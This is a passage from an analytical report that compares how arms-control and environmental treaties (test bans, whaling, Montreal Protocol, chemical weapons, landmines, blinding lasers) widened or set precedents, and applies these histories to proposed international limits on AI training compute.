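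UNIDIR argues that the treaty reduced pressure for a wider rule, whereas a spillover theorist would expect such an obvious gap to increase it. Campaigners had drawn most of their support from fear of radioactive fallout, and once the tests moved underground, the public lost a visible reminder of the arms race. Weapons laboratories went on testing for three decades. France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974. The treaty was well worth having for public health, but it removed much of the political pressure for a complete ban.

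In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban military underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This limit is the closest parallel in this history to a compute threshold. John Edmonds, who later led Britain's delegation to the test-ban talks, said it did not seriously restrain the development of new weapons. Sweden's Alva Myrdal thought it stifled attempts to reach a total ban. President Carter considered it too high to be worth a fight over ratification. A companion treaty of 1976 on civil explosions was more useful because it provided for data exchanges and inspections. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, believed it may have laid some of the groundwork for later verification. If so, experience with inspections helped the next agreement more than the 150-kiloton limit did.

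Carter reopened talks on a complete ban in 1977. His defence officials and laboratories replied that nobody could detect small Soviet tests, and pressed for another threshold instead. He cut his proposal from a permanent ban to five years and then three, and agreed to allow very small explosions. UNIDIR reports that the compromise pleased nobody. The talks stopped after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election.

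Better science weakened the objection that cheating on a nuclear test ban would go undetected, but it did not weaken opposition to the ban. In the late 1980s American and Soviet scientists set up seismic stations around each other's main test sites. Over 14 months they showed that nearby monitoring could pick up a one-kiloton explosion even if someone tried to muffle it. The laboratories then relied more on the argument that they had to test old warheads to make sure the weapons were safe and would work. Better chip monitoring may likewise fail to settle the argument over an AI agreement. Some opponents do worry about cheating, but others want the freedom to continue and will look for another reason to object.

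Other countries tried to complete the ban by amending the treaty. Under Article II of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including the three original parties (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union). It binds every party once a majority that includes those three has ratified it. Indonesia, for example, could come under an underground ban that it had rejected, but the three original parties could not. The MIRI draft gives its two Council members a similar privilege, but unlike them, the three original parties to the 1963 treaty also need the support of a majority of all the parties.

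A third of the parties can force a conference on an amendment. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, persuaded six governments to propose an amendment by August 1988 and spent two years collecting the required signatures. The conference met in New York from 7 to 18 January 1991 (United Nations, *Amendment Conference of the States Parties*, 1991). Britain and the United States had made clear they would block any ban on underground tests, so the amendment never came to a vote. The parties instead voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to let the conference's president keep consulting and perhaps reconvene the conference. The two objectors could not veto this decision because it was procedural.

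The British government told Parliament that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, was a better forum, according to Hansard's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*. The UN General Assembly's *Amendment of the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1991) records that the Assembly passed a resolution on the amendment in December 1991 by 110 votes to 2, with 35 abstentions. Majorities of that size could keep the subject under discussion but could not change the treaty.

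The complete test ban came about differently. The Soviet Union suspended its tests in October 1991 and France in April 1992. In October 1992 the US Congress forced a nine-month suspension on President George H.W. Bush by attaching it to a spending bill, which he signed while calling the provision "highly objectionable". UNIDIR thinks these pauses may well have caused the negotiations that followed. Non-nuclear states also had leverage through another treaty. They had limited the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty to an initial 25 years, so the nuclear powers needed their agreement to extend it in 1995. Drafters who offer an expiry date as protection against widening may not expect it to help produce a second, wider agreement, as this one did.

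The Geneva negotiations on the new treaty required consensus and ended without it on 9 August 1996. The treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. In *30 years later* (2026), IPPNW, an international federation of doctors against nuclear weapons, calls this route unusual for a disarmament treaty.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is not in force. Although 179 states have ratified it, it needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those have not ratified, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48 according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. Russia revoked its ratification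 in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States, as Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) explains.

States have nevertheless almost stopped testing. The head of the treaty's organisation counts fewer than 12 nuclear tests in three decades, compared with more than 2,000 before that. The powers that had tested most had the least to lose by stopping, since they already had decades of data. But the restraint depends on national decisions that a government can reverse, and in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

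### Whaling: new members and a new purpose

The effect of the 1946 whaling convention has changed more than that of any other treaty here, though its stated purpose has stayed the same. Its preamble says that governments want to conserve whale stocks and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The *1946 Whaling Convention* gives each member of the International Whaling Commission one vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, while changes to catch limits, seasons and protected species need three-quarters of the votes cast. A government that objects to such a change within 90 days is not bound by it.

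Any state may join the International Whaling Commission, whether or not it hunts whales. In 1972 a UN conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, and opponents of whaling then worked toward one in steps. In 1979 the Commission banned factory ships from taking any whales except minkes, without clear advice from its own scientists, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada. A proposed ban on killing sperm whales failed in July 1980. NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt* reported 14 votes in favor, 6 against and 4 abstentions, which gave the ban 70% of the votes cast, short of the three-quarters required. A year later the Commission set sperm whale limits at zero nearly everywhere, but left the western North Pacific undecided.

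On 23 July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* lists the seven as Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil, all of which hunted whales. If two of the abstainers had voted no, the proposal would have failed. Thirty-seven governments took part, up from 24 in the sperm whale vote two years earlier. The whaling states had agreed in 1946 to be bound by a three-quarters vote of the members unless they objected, but they had no control over who joined.

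The whaling ban looked temporary because its text, in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, required the Commission to assess the ban's effects by 1990 and consider setting other limits. But lifting the ban also took three-quarters of the votes. Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* reports that members voted 33 to 32 in 2006 for a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary", but it stayed in place. A government considering a "temporary" cap on AI training should check the majority needed to end it as well as the review date.

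The right to object let whaling states exempt themselves from the ban. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, and the ban took effect for the rest on 3 February 1983. Peru withdrew its objection that July. Norway kept its objection, resumed commercial hunting in 1993 and now kills more than 500 minke whales a year, according to EIA, a group that campaigns against whaling.

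Japan withdrew its objection in stages during 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of the fishing grounds off the American coast. Japan's consent was formal but hardly free, so it has the best claim of any state in these histories to have suffered scope creep. It continued hunting under an article that lets governments issue permits for scientific research, and sold the meat.

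Iceland had not objected to the ban on commercial whaling in time. It left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and came back ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the ban. Members disagreed about whether a state could rejoin on such terms, and accepted Iceland by 19 votes to 18, according to the Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002).

These manoeuvres reflected a disagreement among members about what the convention was for. Whaling states held that it conserved whales so that people could hunt them. Many other members had come to oppose all commercial whaling. Science did not settle the matter. Several species had been close to collapse, which justified drastic limits. By the early 1990s the Commission's scientists had worked out a method for setting safe catches of the more plentiful stocks, but the Commission still allowed none. The method gave members who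 wanted to keep the industry going a reason to resume commercial whaling, but it was irrelevant to those who opposed killing whales.

The dispute over commercial whaling also affected indigenous communities that had no part in it. In 2002 a bowhead whale quota for communities in Alaska and Chukotka failed by 32 votes to 11, just short of the three-quarters majority it needed, although the scientists thought the stock could sustain the hunt. Some countries voted no to protest the treatment of Japan. A later compromise proposal, which would have tolerated some commercial whaling for ten years in return for smaller catches, also failed.

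In September 2018, the Commission rejected Japan's last proposal to resume commercial whaling, and Japan left in the middle of 2019. It now hunts commercially in its own waters. By leaving, Japan also lost the legal cover for its research hunts in the Antarctic. It ended those hunts, which benefited the whales there. The Commission lost both its main opponent and its influence over one of the largest whaling nations. In Lima in 2024, members voted 37 to 12 to pass a resolution supporting the ban. EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* notes that Japan no longer had a vote.

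### Chemical weapons: a ban that did not need widening

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, largely avoided scope creep by defining chemical weapons by their purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and amount fit that use. The convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, only determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check, so a poison that appears on no list is still illegal as a weapon.

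Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents late in the Cold War. In March 2018, somebody used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The attack breached the Chemical Weapons Convention as it stood, whoever had ordered it. But governments had no specific duty to declare stocks of these agents, and inspectors had no routine right to look for them.

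Article XV makes the lists easier to change than the rest of the treaty. An ordinary amendment fails if a single party votes against it. A change to the lists recommended by the organisation's 41-member Executive Council takes effect for everyone unless a party objects within 90 days. An objection only moves the decision to the conference of all the parties, and does not exempt the party that makes it.

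In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to the convention's lists. Russia responded with its own list, part of which it later dropped. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and four new entries joined the twelve on the strictest schedule on 7 June 2020. These were the first changes ever made to the lists, and no party withdrew because of them. The agents have no commercial use, so no industry had to give anything up, and Russia could present half of the outcome as its own.

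The parties have argued much more about the permitted purposes. One of these is law enforcement, and some governments asked whether it allows police to spray drugs that knock people out. Russian forces did this in a Moscow theatre in 2002, and more than a hundred hostages died. In 2021 the conference of the parties decided, over Russia's opposition, that the law enforcement purpose does not allow it, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions. Defining a ban by purpose therefore reduces the need to add to it later, but gives the parties more to interpret.

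Applied to AI, the same method would forbid any training run intended to produce superintelligence, however little compute it used. Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft both contain such language. Inspectors would have trouble applying it because they can't infer much about a training run's purpose from its size, as they can from the amount of a chemical. Nobody keeps a hundred tonnes of nerve agent for research, but a run of 10^25 FLOP might produce a coding assistant or something far more dangerous, and its developer may not know which until the run is well advanced.

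### What the outcomes depended on

The table compares the attempts to widen or tighten the four treaties.

| Attempted change | Rule for change | Cost to the states that had to comply | Had new science shown the first scope to be inadequate? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster cuts in CFCs | Adjustment, binding on all | Moderate, with substitutes and aid | Yes | Agreed by consensus |
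| HFCs | Amendment, binding on those that ratify | Moderate, with substitutes, aid and later deadlines | Yes for the climate, no for ozone | 173 of 198 parties bound |
| Underground nuclear tests | Amendment with three vetoes, then a separate treaty | High for nuclear powers, none for most others | No, the gap was deliberate | Amendment blocked, new treaty not in force |
| Whaling moratorium | Three-quarters vote with a right to object | High for a few states, none for most | For some species | Ban in place, Norway exempt, Japan gone |
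| Novichok agents | Council recommendation or conference decision | Almost none | The lists were inadequate, the ban was not | All parties bound |

The rule for changing a treaty explains less about whether it widened than a lawyer might expect. The Montreal Protocol has one of the most coercive rules of the group, but its parties have never needed to use it against anyone. India and its allies had enough procedural power to delay the HFC amendment for years, and then let it through. The rule mattered more where states could not agree. The threat of a British and American veto stopped the amendment to ban underground nuclear tests, and Norway still hunts whales because it could object to the moratorium on commercial whaling.

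The burden on states, and especially which states bore it, fits the outcomes better. India and the Gulf states would have borne the burden of an HFC phase-down and received time, money and exemptions, whereas the whaling states would have borne the burden of the moratorium and were offered a review. Most governments that voted to end whaling or underground nuclear tests had no whaling fleet or nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing by voting yes. When a majority asks a minority for a sacrifice that the majority doesn't share, the minority tends to use whatever exit the treaty provides.

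New science did more to start the arguments than to settle them. It supported faster CFC cuts, but the seismic experiments of the 1980s did not change the US government's position, and the whaling scientists' new method for setting catches did not change any limits. These cases suggest that measurements of algorithmic progress are unlikely by themselves to persuade governments to lower a compute threshold.

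### Which case a training limit resembles

A limit on AI training would work most like the Montreal Protocol. Both set limits that must be lowered over time for the treaty to keep working, and both push producers toward substitutes that the original text doesn't cover. HFCs replaced CFCs, and developers under a training cap would turn to distillation and longer reasoning. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and an equally small group makes the most advanced AI chips and the machines that print them, so members of an AI agreement could, like the Protocol's members, put pressure on outsiders by refusing to trade with them.

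The first problem with comparing the Montreal Protocol to an AI agreement is speed. A Montreal adjustment takes at least a year, because parties must get six months' notice before the meeting and the change takes effect six months after it is formally announced. At Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in a year. The HFC amendment took seven years to negotiate, and even if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, it would drop more than 2,000-fold in that time. Adjustments might just keep up with AI if the parties left a wide margin, but amendments on the Montreal timetable would not.

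Another difference is that chemical companies that gave up CFCs could sell customers the replacement, sometimes at a higher price, while an AI developer that gives up its next model has no equally good product to offer instead. Its government may also want that model for military reasons. In this respect a training limit is closer to the test ban, where the powers with a veto valued the underground tests that the first treaty still allowed. An agreement dominated by the United States and China could likewise go no further than banning the largest training runs, with both governments content to leave the rest unrestricted. The public might react differently, though, because underground tests were out of sight, while people would still use AI systems every day under a training cap and would notice if these caused harm.

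Having few producers also helps less with AI than it did with CFCs. Every refrigerator needs its own charge of gas, so closing the factories eventually ends the supply. But a trained model can be copied very cheaply, and limits on new training don't restrict the copies.

The whaling convention shows the risk of letting states vote on restrictions that don't affect them. Very few states have a company that could train a model at 10^24 FLOP, so in an agreement with one vote per state, most members could lower the threshold without giving anything up. The few affected states would look for exemptions or leave, as Norway and Japan did over whaling. The MIRI draft prevents this by giving the votes to the two states with the most to lose, but that doesn't protect any other state.

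Four histories cannot show how often treaties widen. These are famous because people fought over them, and a treaty that nobody tried to extend leaves historians little to write about. The cases also differ in so many ways that the match between cost and outcome could be a coincidence, and the Montreal Protocol, which every country has joined, is an odd treaty to generalise from. Nor are the cases independent, since non-nuclear states won the 1996 test ban partly through their leverage over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many of the people who tell these stories have a stake in them. UNEP is reviewing a treaty that it helps to run, EIA campaigns against whaling, and UNIDIR's history gives a great deal of credit to the activists who opposed nuclear tests. The explanations for the dates and votes are much less certain than the dates and votes themselves.

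## Comparative studies of precedent: what makes a first agreement influential

An agreement can influence other agreements even if its own scope never changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention still covers only chemical weapons, but anyone who wants to ban another weapon can point to it. This precedent effect isn't scope creep as defined here, because a state has no obligations under the second treaty unless it joins. But a government may fear precedent as much as scope creep. If it accepts a limit on AI training, other governments may cite its signature when they propose a treaty on inference or military AI.

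A first agreement can influence a later one legally, politically or practically. Its influence is legal when drafters reuse its wording or lawyers use it to interpret another text. For example, the bans on chemical weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all begin with a promise "never under any circumstances" to do what they forbid. Its influence is political when opponents can no longer argue that such a thing can't be done. It is practical when the staff, inspectors and campaigners who worked on one subject move on to the next.

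Fehl and Rosert's *It's Complicated* (2020) examines how advocates use existing norms, or shared rules about how states should behave, to promote new ones. Advocates cite an old norm to argue that a new one is necessary, because the problems are alike, and feasible, because governments have already solved one of them. They also cite it to argue that the new norm is only a small step. A government worried about precedent should expect to hear this last argument, which answers the charge that the new norm is radical. For example, a ban on large-scale inference would be a radical proposal today, but much less so after ten years of a ban on large-scale training.

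### Landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

For most of their history, anti-personnel landmines did not have an especially bad reputation. Armies regarded them as cheap, effective and defensive. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes how campaigners changed this in the 1990s with data from field hospitals, photographs of people who had lost limbs, and studies suggesting that mines had little effect on who won a war.

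The campaigners also linked mines to the older taboo on chemical weapons. They argued that mines, like chemical weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, threaten large numbers of people, kill indiscriminately and tend to escape the user's control. Governments had banned chemical weapons instead of just requiring more careful use, and the campaigners said they should do the same with mines. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price, 1998) calls this strategy "grafting". The taboo on chemical weapons had itself drawn on much older rules against poison.

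In 1995 and 1996 governments reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, but they could agree only on weak rules for mines. Canada then launched the Ottawa Process, a separate set of negotiations to ban anti-personnel mines. Only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, and they could make decisions by a two-thirds majority. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. Governments signed the ban in December 1997, 14 months after Canada launched the talks.

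Cluster munitions scatter from ten to several hundred small bombs. Those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later, and campaigners called them "de facto landmines". Norway started the Oslo Process after the CCW again failed to agree on a ban. According to *Cluster Munitions*, a teaching unit on humanitarian arms control, the process followed the Ottawa model. Governments adopted the ban in May 2008. Its duties to clear land and destroy stocks came from the mine ban, and its provision on help for victims was stronger. The mine ban influenced the new treaty by all three routes: drafters had a text to start from, governments had seen that a ban was possible without the major military powers, and many of the same people worked on both.

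The third ban in the series was the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which modelled itself on the landmine campaign, revived scientific evidence about what nuclear weapons do to people. It also built a coalition of non-nuclear governments, academics and retired statesmen, as Rosert and Sauer describe. The treaty passed by 122 votes to 1, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. The borrowing went both ways, since landmine campaigners had compared mines to weapons of mass destruction twenty years before. Although the weapons were very different, campaigners carried mostly the same method from one treaty to the next. They collected evidence of human suffering, left any forum where one state could block a decision, and wrote the strictest text that willing governments would accept.

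### Why cluster munitions took so long

The sequence from 1997 to 2017 omits an earlier failure to restrict cluster munitions. When negotiations on the CCW began in 1978, the agenda included both cluster munitions and incendiary weapons such as napalm, and governments considered both particularly inhumane. The 1980 treaty restricted incendiary weapons but not cluster munitions. Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, attributes the difference largely to how much attention each weapon received. Napalm had become known for burning Vietnamese children, while cluster munitions had no comparable public notoriety. Governments did not ban cluster munitions until 2008.

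Rosert has also proposed that the norms against incendiary weapons and landmines hindered the later norm against cluster munitions. *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a project description from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, describes this as a "permissive effect". To test this, she traced the decisions through several thousand documents from 1945 to 2008. Her later general typology, *Effects of international norms* (2024), classes permissive effects as one kind of unintended effect.

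A government that has just restricted napalm can present itself as humane while keeping its cluster bombs, and a rule that names one weapon may suggest that others are acceptable. Fehl and Rosert point out that norms also compete for attention and officials' time. The 1963 test ban seems to have had a similar effect on underground tests.

If Rosert is right, a first agreement can delay a second and later help produce it. The mine ban might have taken attention away from cluster munitions in the 1990s and then supplied the model for banning them in the 2000s. Similarly, a limit on AI training might reassure the public enough to postpone rules on inference or autonomous weapons for years, even if the drafters of those rules eventually copied it.

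### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW review that failed to ban mines did ban blinding laser weapons, in October 1995. About thirty countries had taken an interest in military lasers since the 1960s. Armies used them to measure distances, guide munitions, communicate and train soldiers. A strong enough beam could also disable a tank by destroying its sensors, and a beam aimed at those sensors could burn the crew's eyes.

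Rosert and Sauer recount a dispute over what to prohibit. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, which would have covered a soldier who used a rangefinder to blind an enemy. The United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The American view prevailed in a closed meeting.

Article 1 of the resulting Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. It does not cover a laser that dazzles people temporarily or one that blinds someone looking through binoculars. Article 2 requires parties to take feasible precautions against blinding people with their other lasers. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental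 effect of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment.

No general ban on laser weapons has followed the protocol. In 2014 the US Navy put a laser on a ship in the Persian Gulf to shoot at drones and small boats, and other militaries have since developed similar weapons. The protocol bans only lasers designed to blind, so it doesn't prohibit weapons designed to burn through a drone.

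The wording may get too much credit, however, because the protocol largely met the main humanitarian objection, which was to permanent blindness. Few people had any reason to campaign against lasers as such. A narrow text is easy to keep narrow when its supporters already have what they wanted. A training limit would not be as easy to keep narrow if its supporters wanted to prevent superintelligence by any route.

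The protocol on blinding lasers did influence the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Campaigners against these weapons often cite it as evidence that a ban need not wait for victims, since governments banned blinding lasers before armies brought them into regular use. Rosert and Sauer think the comparison is a poor guide to strategy. People can easily imagine blindness, and a blinding laser is a recognisable object. But autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and it causes no characteristic injury. They recommend a duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban on a category of weapon.

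The words "specifically designed" therefore kept other lasers outside the ban, but they could not stop people from using the ban as an example. By negotiating over wording, a government mainly controls how far an agreement's scope can expand through legal interpretation.

### Six factors, three cases

The table compares what followed the landmine and laser bans on six factors that might explain a precedent's influence.

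| Factor | Landmines to cluster munitions | Landmines and cluster munitions to nuclear weapons | Blinding lasers to other lasers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likeness of the next subject | High, both leave explosives that kill civilians later | Low in military use, higher in harm to civilians | High in technology, low in injury |
| Clear stopping line in the earlier ban | Yes, mines set off by a person | Yes | Yes, weapons designed to blind permanently |
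| Organisation that carries the idea on | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Support of major powers for the earlier ban | Mostly absent | Mostly absent | Strong |
| Perceived success of the earlier ban | High | High | High |
| Clause denying precedent | None | None | None, but incidental blinding excluded |
| Did a further ban follow? | Yes, after 11 years | Yes, after 9 more | No |

Every earlier ban had a fairly clear line and a good reputation, so those two factors can't explain why the outcomes differed. Likeness explains the differences poorly. Only the carrying organisation and the position of the major powers match the outcomes, and three cases are far too few to establish that either had an effect.

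A ban does not always spread to the most similar weapon. Anti-vehicle mines resemble anti-personnel mines more closely than cluster munitions do, and they also kill civilians, but no treaty bans them. The 1997 ban covers mines designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them, and governments that wanted to keep anti-vehicle mines could rely on that definition. Campaigners turned instead to cluster munitions, which maimed civilians in the same way as anti-personnel mines. They saw the two weapons as alike because of the injuries they caused, though engineers might have grouped the weapons differently.

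A clear line seems to keep a ban from spreading to closely related activities, but it does little to prevent campaigns against more distant ones. Other lasers and anti-vehicle mines remained legal after the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, while campaigners went on to target cluster bombs, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. Schelling's idea of conspicuous limits helps explain why armies stop where they do, but it was not meant to explain what campaigners take up next.

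The evidence that organisations help carry a precedent forward is better, because it includes issues that never reached negotiations. Rosert and Sauer cite research by Charli Carpenter on Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which act as gatekeepers in this field. Negotiations followed on small arms, which the two organisations took up, but not on depleted uranium ammunition, which they neglected. Both also backed the laser ban, but the Red Cross worked mainly by persuading officials, with four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, and the effort left no mass campaign that could move on to another issue. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, by contrast, grew to more than a thousand organisations.

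Even a large and experienced campaign can struggle. By May 2020 the campaign against autonomous weapons had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, and veterans of the landmine and cluster munition bans helped to run it, but only 30 states supported its call for a ban. The gatekeepers may also have chosen subjects that already looked promising, in which case the correlation Carpenter found overstates their influence.

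Support from major powers apparently isn't necessary for a precedent to spread, and may even hinder it. The United States helped to write the laser ban and made sure it didn't go further than American interests allowed. It had no such control over the mine ban, which it didn't join, so the supporters were free to write a strict text and use it again. But a treaty without the major powers may not change what they do. In July 2023 the United States decided to give Ukraine cluster munitions, which was lawful because neither country had joined the ban on them. In *Beyond Black and White* (2023), a Völkerrechtsblog interview with Rosert and Sauer, Rosert argued that the transfer violated a norm even if it broke no law. A sceptical essay from IFHV, an institute for humanitarian law in Bochum, describes a growing gap between efforts to expand the laws of war and what the armed forces who must apply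 them consider appropriate.

A first agreement has more influence when it is seen as a success. *Banning Evil*, an article in a student journal, credits the cluster ban partly to the example of the mine ban, which by Rosert and Sauer's account has almost ended the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines among most states. Failure can lead to new agreements just as readily. The weak rules on mines in 1996 drove governments to the Ottawa process, and the CCW's failure on cluster munitions helped drive them to the Oslo process. An agreement's reputation can also fade. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster ban, citing the threat from Russia. Later that year it gave notice that it would leave the mine ban, as did Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, and these withdrawals may also set a precedent.

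### Clauses that deny precedent

A cautious government can ask for a "without prejudice" clause, under which signing an agreement does not affect the parties' positions on some other question. The usual model is Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Seven of its twelve original parties claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. Each government feared that cooperating might look like admitting that it had no claim or that another country did.

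Article IV removes this fear in two steps. First, nothing in the treaty counts as giving up a claim, or as recognising or refusing to recognise anyone else's. Second, nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Without the second step, a government could have signed, built research stations for thirty years and then cited them as proof of ownership, and other states would have had to protest against each one.

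The clause has worked well for more than sixty years, though states have had to act carefully to keep it working. When Australia submitted data on the limits of its continental shelf to a UN commission in 2004, it included the shelf off the Antarctic territory it claims but asked the commission not to examine that part for the time being. This preserved Australia's position without forcing other states to reject it.

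The Antarctic Treaty influenced other agreements despite Article IV, which its drafters did not intend as a barrier to such influence. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 follows it in forbidding military bases, and also gives parties a right to visit one another's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Article IV itself became a precedent when a 1980 convention on Antarctic marine life repeated its protection for territorial claims.

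An example closer to AI is the interim agreement on strategic missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It let the Soviet Union have more missile launchers, but Article VII said that its obligations would not prejudice the scope or terms of later limits. In 1974 the two governments agreed to give each side the same ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers combined. The clause explains little of that change, because the US Congress had demanded equality in any future treaty. The agreement's unit of measurement and means of checking lasted longer than its numbers. The two governments kept counting launchers, and later treaties repeated the 1972 promise not to interfere with the satellites that each side used to check the other.

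Denial clauses are therefore worth having, but only to counter one party's argument that another's signature or later conduct amounts to consent. Campaigners and other outsiders can still point out that a ban exists and cite the agreement however they like. The clauses also don't affect what inspectors have learned, and the parties can drop them later if they agree to.

For a training limit, a clause on the Antarctic model would state that joining does not show a party's view on limits on inference, research or smaller clusters. It should also state that nothing the parties or inspectors do under the agreement is evidence of such a view. This would rule out arguments based on later practice, which the Vienna Convention otherwise allows. A government more worried about the inspectors' tools would need a different protection, such as a rule that inspectors may use chip records only to check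 the training limit.

### What a training limit would pass on

The legal wording of a training limit and the system for checking compliance would have different effects as precedents. The wording includes a definition of training, a method for counting operations and a threshold. The system consists of the people, records and instruments that show where AI chips are and how they are being used. The table compares how useful each would be to drafters of other agreements.

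| Possible later agreement | Use of the wording | Use of the machinery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A limit on large-scale inference | Some, since the unit is the same | High, since the work uses the same chips and buildings |
| Rules for military AI in data centres | Some | High, if states admit inspectors |
| Rules for models that could help to design pathogens | High, with a lower number | Low for small runs |
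| A ban on autonomous weapons | Almost none | Low, because a weapon can run on a few small chips |
| An agreement on sharing the gains from AI | None | Some, as a basis for taxing computing |

The wording has already spread in a small way within one document. President Biden's 2023 order set one threshold for general models and a lower one, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But a threshold only makes sense where more computation means more danger. It would not suit a rule on drones that attack people, because such a drone can be dangerous even if its software took less than 10^24 FLOP to train.

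The machinery for enforcing a limit on AI training could serve any agreement about work that needs many AI chips in one place. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence work, whistleblowers and measurements of power consumption. Governments could then use the list for other purposes, as with Volokh's registers. Scher and colleagues also want to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves. Finer control through these mechanisms would let owners use their chips for a wider range of safe purposes, with fewer inspections. It would also allow the same mechanisms to enforce more kinds of rule, so the equipment that makes a training limit least burdensome may also make it the most influential precedent.

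A working limit would also weaken the objection that nobody can verify an agreement on AI. The evidence would apply only to large data centres, but opponents of other AI agreements tend to state the objection more generally, so advocates could reply that inspectors had been visiting data centres for years. This political effect seems likely to matter well beyond the subjects that the inspection system suits.

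The other factors are mixed. As with the protocol on blinding laser weapons, major powers would write a US–China agreement to suit themselves and could decline to negotiate another. More people would be in a position to carry the precedent forward than there were for the laser protocol, including inspectors, the engineers who build monitoring devices, and groups such as MIRI that have published their next steps. The agreement's threshold would be a worse place to stop than the laser protocol's threshold of permanent blindness. Its success would be hard to demonstrate, because if no superintelligence appeared, sceptics could say that none was coming. The inspectors' record would be easier to judge, which is another reason to expect the inspection system to be more influential than the agreement's wording.

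Drafters who want a weak precedent could copy the laser protocol and define the banned activity by its design, for example as training "specifically designed" to produce superintelligence. The ban would then not cover ordinary large models. But like the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban by purpose, it would depend on knowing what the developer intended. A government may accept that for lasers, because one misused rangefinder injures a few soldiers, but it is unlikely to accept it for AI if it believes that a single training run could end in catastrophe.

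### Precedent or shared cause?

Later bans may follow earlier ones because the same conditions produced both. After the Cold War, many governments paid more attention to the safety of individuals and less to the defence of borders, which helped the campaign against mines and would have helped a campaign against cluster munitions even without the mine ban. The same governments also tended to lead each effort. Norway hosted the conferences that started the work on cluster munitions, and in 2013 it hosted the first of three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. A country with a strong interest in disarmament might have done both without learning anything from the mine ban.

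Separate events also played a part. *Banning Evil* points to a Norwegian government that took office in 2005 with a policy of banning cluster munitions, and to the war in Lebanon the following year. Norway went ahead with a moratorium even though cluster munitions made up 40% of its arsenal and supposedly failed less than 1% of the time. UNIDIR's *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the cluster ban, also discusses southern Lebanon just before turning to the start of the Oslo Process. The example of the mine ban might have had no effect in 2008 without the war, which on its own might have led only to another weak protocol.

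The same difficulty arises with larger changes. In *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, O'Mahoney (2024) considers why conquests, declarations of war and peace treaties have all declined or disappeared. He argues that all of them followed from one earlier change, when states stopped accepting war as a legitimate way to settle disputes, rather than each change encouraging the next.

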